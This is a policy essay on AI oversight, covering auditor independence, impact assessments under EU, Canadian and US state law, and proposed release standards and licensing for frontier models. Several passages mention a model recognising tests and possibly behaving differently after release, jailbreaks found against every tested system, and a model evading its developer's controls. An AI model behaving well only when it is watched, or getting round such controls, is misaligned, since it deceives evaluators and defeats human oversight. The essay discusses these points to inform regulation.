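### Arthur Andersen and the problem of payment

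Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation and advised on the Illinois and California bills, argues that accounting firms risk their reputations whenever they approve a company's accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud became public in 2001.

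Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though it had an enormous reputation to lose. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from other work for the company, so a strict audit risked losing it the consulting work too. Those fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but an AI auditor could depend far more on a single client. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so a specialist firm that lost one might lose a fifth of its possible clients.

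Financial auditing also stopped relying on reputation. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies, banned those firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. California's ban on auditing one's own work resembles the ban on selling other services. Neither California nor Illinois has anything like the inspection board. California can investigate a registered auditor after a complaint but has no programme of routine inspections. Both states ban fees that depend on the audit's result, but neither stops a company from replacing an auditor it finds too strict.

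The analogy with financial auditing is even weaker when it comes to what auditors examine. Accountants have detailed rules for deciding whether a sale counts as revenue this year, and they mostly check things that have already happened. A safety auditor may have to judge what someone could do with a model in the future. Financial auditing is therefore a useful guide to how to organise safety auditors, but not to how much confidence their reports deserve.

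The White House Accord offers less protection than either state law. In November, Desai complained in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wanted minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and outside review of assessors' work. Another auditor made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

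Both have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI assessments and would gain if the government made accreditation the norm. The criticism is still sound, and it is more pressing because the companies agreed to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. The Accord does borrow one good idea from financial auditing. As Desai notes, an independent committee of the company's board is supposed to oversee the findings and the response to them.

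The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers should not choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. This deals with the main weakness of the Illinois and California rules, because an auditor could upset a developer without risking next year's contract. But developers would pay the fees only if they opted in, so those with the most to hide could stay out. Congress could fix this by making participation compulsory for the largest developers.

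Khan suggests that the government might do the assessments itself, since with so few laboratories this could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing profession. The Federation of American Scientists is warier of relying on agencies, because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed them to more partisan influence. The choice depends partly on whether pressure from the companies or from the President is the greater worry. Private auditors would be somewhat protected from both if a public clearinghouse assigned and inspected them. That makes the clearinghouse the more attractive plan, as long as its own staff are hard to dismiss.

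### Scarce experts, secrets and models that change

Even well-paid, independent auditors need to understand the work. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team should match the development team role by role, because it can't audit a role it lacks. Few people outside the AI companies have trained a frontier model, and independence rules exclude some of those who have just left. At a California hearing, the state's Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no clear standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal.

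The shortage is real but may be manageable at first, because a few good teams would be enough if only about five companies need a demanding audit. Some team members could be accountants rather than machine-learning researchers, since accountants already know how to trace a decision through a company's records and test whether a control works. Desai argues that AI assessments need both kinds of expertise. AB 1405 makes it easy for accountants to take part by letting them follow their profession's own standards, but an accounting licence doesn't show that someone can test a model.

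Disclosing audit reports may also expose trade secrets or help attackers, a concern raised in NTIA's consultation. Some redaction is therefore reasonable, but the company decides what to remove. Amodei promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but wanted to keep the right to withhold proprietary, legally privileged and security-sensitive information. Edwards expected such redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

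Khan proposes that companies file a complete copy confidentially with a regulator and that somebody have the power to settle disputes over redactions. Illinois adopted neither proposal. The company only has to give the attorney general the redacted version, though it must explain what kind of material it removed and why. The auditor can compare the company's redacted safety framework and model reports with the originals. But nobody outside the company has to check the redactions in the audit report before it comes out, and the earliest routine check would be the next year's audit.

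Finally, a company may release several models between yearly audits, or train an existing one further. Results from a model evaluation can be out of date within weeks. The findings of a compliance audit stay current longer, because the company's procedure for testing new models may stay the same while the models change. The Illinois Act partly addresses this by requiring a fresh report with every new or substantially modified model, but the developer writes that report, not an independent auditor.

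Desai describes a new service from the main US accountancy body and AIUC, a certifier of AI agents, that combines an ordinary audit of security controls with quarterly technical tests. A fixed schedule probably doesn't suit a frontier model. It would make more sense to repeat the important tests whenever the developer adds substantial training, gives the model new tools or weakens a safeguard. Auditors could then use the yearly visit to check whether the developer reported those changes honestly.

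## What is an impact assessment, and does it suit a model with many uses?

An impact assessment is normally done by the organisation that wants to build or use a system, rather than by an independent auditor, and it should come before any harm occurs. It suits a product with one purpose, such as a hiring tool, much better than a general-purpose model, because no single company knows both how a general-purpose model was trained and how it is used. Lawmakers have mostly responded by asking the companies that train models and those that use them to assess different things. In 2026 the European Union postponed its version of this arrangement, and Colorado repealed its own before it took effect.

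### From dams to automated decisions

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency that wants to build a dam or approve a pipeline must first study the likely damage and the alternatives. Agencies have traditionally published a draft of the study and taken comments on it. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act requires agencies to consider environmental damage but not to avoid it.

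The EU applied the idea to personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. Since 2018, an organisation has had to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation must describe its plans, explain why they are necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and choose precautions. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection regulator, which can forbid the plan.

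Canada's federal government turned the assessment into a scored questionnaire. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that assists or replaces officials' judgement. A department answers about 80 questions before launching such a system, according to *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023). The department receives one score for the system's risks and another for how well it plans to manage them, and the two scores together place the system at one of four levels. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains.

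A system for deciding benefit claims that gets 53 per cent of the possible risk points would be at level III, which starts at 51 per cent. If the department's precautions earn at least 80 per cent of the points available for them, the tool cuts the risk score by 15 per cent, from 53 to about 45. That moves the system to level II, where the department may let it decide claims without an official. This rewards departments for planning precautions, but it also gives them a reason to overstate those precautions, since they fill in the form themselves.

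Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line with the directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a study of Canadian AI rules. The directive does not apply to private companies, but a June 2026 privacy bill would require them to disclose and explain automated decisions with significant effects.

### One hiring tool, assessed twice

Most impact assessments follow roughly the same steps. The assessor describes the system, identifies the people it could affect, rates how likely and how severe each harm would be, chooses precautions, records the remaining risk and later reviews the assessment.

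Suppose a public hospital wants to use a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. A software firm built the tool on a large developer's general-purpose model. The hospital could assess the tool, and the developer could assess the model.

| Step | Hospital assesses the hiring tool | Developer assesses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | Knows the purpose, but not what the model learned from | Knows the training, but not what customers will build |
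| Identify the people affected | Everyone who applies for a nursing job | Potentially anyone |
| Rate likelihood and severity | Can compare results for different groups of applicants | Can test abilities, but not most real uses |
| Choose precautions | Can have a recruiter check every rejection | Can train the model to refuse some requests, but cannot supply the recruiter |
| Record the remaining risk | Can report any remaining gap between groups | Can report test results for particular dangers |
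| Review | May not know when the model changes | May not know when customers find new uses |

The hospital can learn a lot without knowing anything about the training. It could run the tool on 1,000 old applications, 600 from women and 400 from men. If the tool shortlists 300 of the women and 260 of the men, the pass rates are 50 and 65 per cent, a ratio of 0.77, which is below the four-fifths benchmark. The hospital might discover that the tool marks people down for career breaks, get the software firm to correct this, and test again.

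The hospital does not have a good idea of what else to look for. The model may also underrate applicants whose English suggests they grew up abroad. The hospital will find this only if somebody thinks to test for it, while the developer may already know about it from its own tests or other customers' complaints.

The developer has the opposite problem. In principle, it would need to work out:

expected harm = sum over all uses of (people affected × chance of harm to each × severity)

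A developer can use tests to estimate roughly how often the model makes certain mistakes, but not how many people a product will affect if nobody has invented it yet. The severity of a mistake also depends on the use, since an incorrect drug dose is harmless in a novel but could kill a patient.

Even describing the model's purpose is awkward. The California Privacy Protection Agency's privacy rules (CPPA, 2026) do not let a company describe its purpose in generic terms such as "to improve our services". That requirement is sensible for a hiring tool, but an honest description of what a general-purpose model is for would have to be generic.

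The usual scoring method is also a problem. Many organisations rate likelihood and severity from one to five and multiply the two, so a trivial harm that is almost certain scores five, the same as a very unlikely catastrophe. This matters little for the hospital, because most of the harms it is considering are of similar size. For a frontier model, the method hides the most important difference, which is between trivial harms and catastrophes.

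### Giving the assessment to the deployer

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain deployers (organisations that use AI systems) to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The hospital would have to state how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool could affect, what might go wrong, who will supervise it and how applicants can complain. It can use information from the tool's provider, and it must send the results to a regulator.

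Article 27 applies only to public bodies, private firms providing public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A supermarket that used AI to hire cashiers would be exempt, although it would probably still need a data protection impact assessment.

A data protection assessment is not an adequate substitute. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, points out that these assessments focus on harms from processing personal data, and that in practice most organisations prioritise data security. The supermarket could store every CV securely and still treat applicants unfairly.

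The EU amended the Act in 2026, and deployers may now refer to their data protection assessment wherever it already covers a required point. EDRi accepts that this could avoid duplication, but fears that some deployers will claim the data protection assessment covers everything. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then may escape most of the duties unless somebody substantially modifies them, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring the systems they already use into compliance.

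California's rules, by contrast, have been in force since 1 January 2026. A business covered by the state's privacy law must assess the risks before it lets software make a significant decision about somebody, such as whether to hire them, without human involvement. The business must explain the software's logic and limitations, list its own precautions and decide whether the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. It must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a change that increases the risk. It has until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026.

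A company could avoid this trigger by giving a recruiter real influence over the decision. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the recruiter must understand the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Simply approving the software's recommendations would not count. Other triggers might still apply, for instance if the company processes sensitive data.

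California also deals with part of the deployer's information problem. A company that supplies decision-making technology trained on personal information must give its business customers all the facts available to it that they need for their own assessments. This could be very useful to the hospital's counterpart in the private sector. But the supplier does not have to gather new information, and the developer of the underlying model might argue that it supplies a general model rather than decision-making technology.

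Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required deployers to carry out impact assessments, review their systems annually and publish summaries, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators delayed the act and then replaced it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that senators introduced the replacement on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May.

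The new law does not require impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, deployers must tell people when they use an automated tool for important decisions. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the tool's role and, if commercially reasonable, offer a human review. These duties would help a rejected nurse, but nobody would have to check in advance whether the tool rejects one group more than another. Colorado's separate privacy law still requires assessments of some profiling, but it excludes job applicants. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law.

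Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will require developers of decision-making tools to document the tools' intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. The law leaves out most general-purpose models. It exempts a chatbot if nobody markets it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. A company also does not count as a developer if its component ends up in a hiring tool without its actual knowledge. That seems fair to a company that could not have known, but it gives model developers a good reason not to ask what their customers are building. Legislators gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, enough for less than half a full-time post.

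### Asking the developer about a few catastrophes

The other approach is to ask the developer only about dangers that depend little on the customer. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do this by listing a few catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons.

A developer can carry out this kind of assessment because it can test a model for a dangerous ability before release, without knowing who the customers will be. The developer can still only guess how likely someone is to misuse that ability. But for harms this severe, knowing that the model has the ability is reason enough to take precautions.

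Both approaches can miss ordinary harms that recur across many products. Suppose 500 employers use tools built on the same model, and a flaw in the model causes each employer to wrongly reject 20 people a year. That makes 10,000 people, but each employer's assessment could show at most 20 of them, and some employers would attribute those to chance. The developer is best placed to find the flaw, but wrongful rejections are not on the list of catastrophes. The EU's code of practice comes closest to covering them, because signatories with the most advanced models must at least consider fundamental rights.

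It would make more sense for developers to also test a few common high-stakes uses, such as hiring and medical advice, and give the results to their customers. Each customer could then assess what is specific to its own product and the people it affects. This would add work for developers, but much less than if thousands of customers each had to look for the same flaw.

The two approaches are also hard to separate in law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that many state AI laws mix duties on development with duties on deployment, for instance by requiring risk assessments before a company puts a hiring system into use. If Congress overrode state laws on developing models, courts might have to decide whether such an assessment counts as a duty on development or on deployment.

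### Who takes part, and who sees the result?

Canada requires the most disclosure of the four. Since 2023, departments have had to publish both the assessment and the findings of an expert peer review before launch. The GDPR does not require organisations to publish their assessments. The EU's fundamental rights assessments will go to regulators, and public bodies will also have to put a summary in an EU database.

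In California, the public will not see the assessments. By 1 April 2028, companies must tell the agency how many they have done and what kinds of data these involved, and an executive must confirm under penalty of perjury that the company carried them out. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports, and the company must supply them within 30 days.

California had planned to require more. The CPPA first invited comments in February 2023 and adopted the rules in July 2025 (CPPA, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). The state's Chamber of Commerce complained that the draft turned a privacy law into "broad AI regulation" (CalChamber (2025)), and wanted the restrictions on training removed and the risk assessments revised.

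Businesses got much of this. CPPA explains in its statement of reasons that it deleted references to generative models from the rule on training and kept the rule for tools intended for significant decisions, facial recognition and similar uses. It also dropped several filing requirements after commenters asked for less work. One especially unfortunate change is that companies must still identify how their plans could harm people's privacy but no longer have to document those harms in the report. A regulator who demands the report may not learn which harms the company considered.

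BSA reasonably worries that publishing assessments would make them less thorough. That supports sending full reports to a regulator in confidence, but it doesn't justify leaving out the harms.

Affected people have no firm right to take part under any of these rules. The GDPR requires organisations to seek their views only "where appropriate". California requires a company to involve the employees who handle the data, but consulting consumers or advocacy groups is optional. Involving affected people is a matter of fairness, and it can also reveal problems early. A nurse trained abroad, for example, might have warned the hospital about the language problem before anybody ran a test.

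Outsiders may not be able to tell why a system has no impact assessment. The AI Act lets a provider decide that a system used in a high-risk field is not itself high-risk. The provider must register that decision, but since the 2026 amendments it no longer has to publish its reasons, a change EDRi criticised.

Colorado officials have been consulting on detailed rules since the new law passed. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules in October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Neither side could use this consultation to restore or remove impact assessments, because the legislature had already decided that question.

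### Do assessments change decisions?

There is little good evidence on whether impact assessments change what organisations do, partly because nobody can observe what an organisation would have done without one. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) gave 38 university students roles such as product manager and asked them to assess an imagined generative AI system, using a form from the Canadian government, the US government or Microsoft. It found preliminary evidence that the exercise changed how the students saw the risks. The students also raised doubts about whether the forms would help them to foresee and prevent harm. The effect could easily be smaller in a company, where staff have launch dates and sales targets to meet.

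Impact assessments have a much longer record in environmental law. A White House review found that environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took about four and a half years on average, and the final documents typically ran to hundreds of pages. Agencies write so much partly because opponents can sue over anything they leave out. Some projects improved during the process, but an AI developer would release several generations of models in four and a half years.

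A British case shows what a regulator can achieve when a company builds on somebody else's model. In 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, to its messaging app Snapchat. That October the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, issued a preliminary notice that Snap might not have properly assessed the risks, particularly to children. Snap revised its assessment, and in May 2024 the regulator closed the case because it was satisfied with the new version and the precautions. The intervention improved the assessment and probably the precautions, but the chatbot remained available throughout.

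*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, observes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutions' incentives and on how they carry out the assessments. These conditions can differ greatly, as the forms in the classroom study show. The Canadian form was compulsory and public, while the US form was optional and had no review process.

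In California, someone who helps decide whether the project goes ahead must review and approve each assessment. This should prevent a company from leaving the whole job to a junior employee, but the approver may also be the person who most wants to launch the product.

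## What standards could a model have to meet before release?

In California, the person who approves an impact assessment may be the one who most wants to launch the product. A release standard can give the decision to release a model to someone outside the company, but the standards now in force in the United States mostly leave it with the developer. Large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and some let the government test the model first. In December 2026, members of Congress proposed two stricter systems. One would let the government block a model that failed official standards, and the other would require a regulator's approval before any release.

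| Standard | Who decides on release | Evidence | If the model does badly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and a report | Developer | Its own tests | It may still release the model, but must follow its own framework | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |
| Notify the government | Developer | What it tells officials | Officials need some other power to act | The US reporting rule proposed in 2024 |
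| Allow government testing | Developer | Its own tests and the government's | Officials can ask for changes | CAISI's agreements, Executive Order 14409 |
| Meet a set threshold | Developer, unless officials block the release | Tests against official standards | The developer must fix the model or keep it back | SAFE AI Act draft |
| Obtain approval | Regulator | Outside assessments | The regulator refuses | MONITOR Act |

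The order is only a rough guide to strictness. A regulator that approved every application would protect people less than a careful company following its own demanding framework.

### Publishing a framework and a report

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and their reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that using outside evaluators is optional.

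SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. If a company's own tests suggested that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the company could still release it, as long as it followed its framework and did not mislead the public about the risk. The law's strictness therefore depends largely on what each company promises. If a company promises never to release a model above some level of danger, that promise becomes its release standard, which the state can enforce until the company changes it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

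Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It works in much the same way, but the version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. According to CSIS, the New York bill also lost its requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition.

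In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained such a "kill switch", and that only the modest state rules became law, which largely match what companies already do. That analysis ends in June 2026, and opinion has since shifted. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies in November.

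### Notifying the government

Notification rules give officials information that the public may not get. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would have required regular reports, and the EU requires notice of models that reach its computation threshold. In the U.S. Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran has introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

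A month's notice of a release would let officials warn software companies that a model good at finding security holes was about to become available, whereas an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong. But notice alone doesn't let anyone delay the model, so it is most useful when combined with another power, such as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

### Letting the government test the model

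CAISI can test models before release because developers have agreed to it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

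Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. NIST credits the agreements with encouraging voluntary improvements but gives no figure for how many models developers changed or delayed as a result.

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House briefly considered requiring models to be "proven safe" before release. Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, talked about such an order, but the one issued in June set up only a voluntary system, according to CSIS.

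The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the June order, Executive Order 14409, works. National security agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the models before the general public. None of these terms lets officials refuse a release.

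The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes having the checking done by federally funded research centres, which do not take developers' money. That would help, although the centres depend on contracts with the agencies whose work they would be checking. Because the tests are secret, a developer also can't tell in advance whether its next model will be covered. This is harder to fix, because developers could train their models to do well on published tests.

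### Voluntary on paper

The government has already gone further than the order. The Commerce Department's June ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 also covered a second Anthropic model, Mythos 5, and applied to the company's own foreign employees. The ban took effect at once, and because Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it had to disable both models for everyone. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) objects that the department cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards.

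OpenAI then agreed to a government request to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that this formalised government approval of frontier models, and that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic. "Formalised" seems too strong, since no rule required OpenAI to seek approval. But an informal approval system has most of the drawbacks of a licence and few of its protections, because developers have no published criteria to meet, no deadline for an answer and no clear way to appeal.

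OpenAI's plan for federal rules, published in June, would make testing by CAISI compulsory but would not let CAISI block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

As a rough estimate, if five developers each released six covered models a year and each test took 30 days, CAISI would have to run 30 evaluations a year, with two or three under way at any time. It completed its first 40 or so in about 20 months, or roughly 24 a year. The number of tests therefore looks manageable, but a test that might delay a release would need to be more thorough than a voluntary one, and developers would have more reason to dispute it.

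### Thresholds and approval

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said they were still seeking input from experts. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, wanted companies to show "they've done their homework" before a model is widely used.

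Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. An emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months, when developers would probably have replaced today's models several times.

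Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day after the SAFE draft came out. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the assessments. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

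The main difference between a threshold and a licence is that a pure threshold lets the developer release a model unless somebody finds that it fails, while a licence makes the developer wait until officials approve it. By that measure MONITOR is the stricter bill, yet Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the current proposals. Their view is reasonable, because SAFE would have the government do the testing itself and would cover models that a company uses only internally.

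Congress has considered similar ideas before. A 2024 Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. A 2025 bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have given the job to the Energy Department and barred developers from selling an advanced system across state lines until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). One of the bill's stated purposes was to collect the data Congress would need to decide how to regulate AI, so developers would have had to meet criteria while the government was still finding out which criteria made sense.

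Senate negotiators were working on another version in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a general legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas the SAFE draft, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

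### Why a threshold is hard to write

Legislators usually define thresholds by the harm a model could cause, but testers measure what a model does in a test. For example, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic privately offered to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

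No test can show that a model would harm 51 people. Officials would have to estimate who might misuse the model, how much it would help them and whether anyone would stop them, and the developer could dispute every step. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. That is probably right, because the government currently improvises with export controls and doesn't have to prove any particular level of harm. Whether this is a flaw in the draft depends on how much one trusts officials to improvise.

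A threshold based on test results would be more precise, but it has problems too. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's model. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's computer network. The model completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The best earlier model had averaged 16 steps and never finished.

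Suppose the law had banned any model that could complete this attack. With a success rate of 30 per cent, testers would have missed the ability 70 per cent of the time if they made one attempt, 34 per cent if they made three and about 3 per cent if they made ten. A developer that tested briefly could honestly report that its model had failed to complete the attack. The institute also allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and expected the model to do better with more. A law would therefore have to specify both the number of attempts and the tokens allowed for each. Even then, a criminal with more money might try harder than the testers did.

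Suppose instead that the law banned models that succeeded more than half the time. Mythos Preview would have passed, with 3 successes in 10 attempts. But with only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, so the testers could not have been sure it was below the limit. A 50 per cent limit is also wrong for this danger, because a hacker can try again after a failed attempt.

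The test could also have made the model look more dangerous than it was. The simulated network had no human defenders, so success there did not prove that the model could break into a well-protected company. Newer models are much better at such attacks, so if the 2026 test remained the legal threshold, every leading model might fail it. Release decisions would then depend on whether the safeguards around each model were good enough.

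Setting a threshold for safeguards is no easier. By the end of 2025 the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some took far more work than others. If a single narrow jailbreak counted as a failure, as it apparently did for Fable 5, no developer could release a model. A better rule might require safeguards to withstand a set number of hours of attack by experts, but someone would still have to decide the number of hours and the level of expertise.

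Some models recognise tests, which makes good results harder to trust. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote in its answers that it thought it was being tested. A model might behave well because it recognises a test, then behave differently after release. A binding threshold would make results even harder to trust by giving developers a reason to train models to do well on the official tests, whether or not this made them safer.

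Thresholds are still useful, because these difficulties arise almost entirely with models that pass. This favours rules that block a release after a specific bad result, without treating a good result as proof of safety.

### Open-weight models cannot come back

The Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can't switch off copies running on other people's computers, and users can remove the safeguards. A release standard for open-weight models therefore has to cover what a model can do after someone has tampered with it.

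In February 2024, NTIA asked the public about powerful models with widely available weights, as President Biden's executive order had required. It asked how their risks and benefits compared with those of closed models, how long open models took to catch up with closed ones, and what the government could do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

NTIA's report of July 2024 relied on the idea of marginal risk:

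marginal risk = risk if the weights are public − risk that would exist anyway

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk from existing tools, which include closed models, search engines and textbooks. If 100 criminals a year could carry out some attack with those tools, and 110 could after a developer published its model's weights, the marginal risk is the extra 10. This is a sensible way to avoid attributing to a model the risk from information that anyone can find in a library.

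Judging each release against what is already available can also mislead, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each enabled 10 more criminals would double the number from 100 to 200, although no single release added much. A government using this approach would need to track the total as well.

NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if the risks grew. The advice fitted the models of 2024 fairly well, but it depended on someone doing the monitoring and noticing a danger before a developer published the weights.

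Since then the Trump administration has become more enthusiastic about open models, which its 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged. Open-weight models have also become much more capable, and many of the best are Chinese. CAISI has done some of the monitoring. In 2026 NIST published CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. But Z.ai had already released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model when CAISI finished its assessment, so the findings could help people prepare but not stop anyone from downloading the model.

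An American release standard would have little effect on a Chinese developer that publishes its weights online. Congress could forbid American companies from hosting the model, but determined users would find it elsewhere. This weakens the case for strict rules on American open-weight models that are no more capable than Chinese ones people can already download. It weakens the case for rules on the world's most capable model much less, because releasing that model's weights would give everyone capabilities they did not have before.

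As a compromise, developers could first offer a new model through their own servers, then publish the weights months later if nothing alarming had emerged. Researchers and small companies would have to wait, but they could still eventually run and study the model themselves.

Measuring marginal risk is getting more attention. CAISSI (formerly CAISI) is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", according to NIST. Uplift is the amount by which AI improves what a person can do. Researchers typically measure it by giving the same task to people with and without the model. The result is much closer to what a regulator wants to know than a score on a list of questions, but these trials are slow, and nobody can run a realistic trial of building a biological weapon.

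### Should developers need a licence?

The best argument for licensing is that some harms are too large to deal with afterwards. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the state frontier laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, which would be far too small for a disaster that killed thousands of people. Lawsuits could cost far more, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has too little reason to guard against damage beyond that amount. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wrote a model licensing bill, similarly argued that private AI companies "lack the right incentives" to address the risk fully, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *RTFB*.

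A licence could also give people a reason to trust AI without relying on the developer's word. But if the regulator approved every application, a licence could make people more confident in models that were no safer than before.

Opponents worry most about delay. A model that finds security holes can help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, so keeping it off the market for three months also delays the repairs. Early access for trusted partners, as in Executive Order 14409, partly solves this for power companies and banks, but it does less for a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software.

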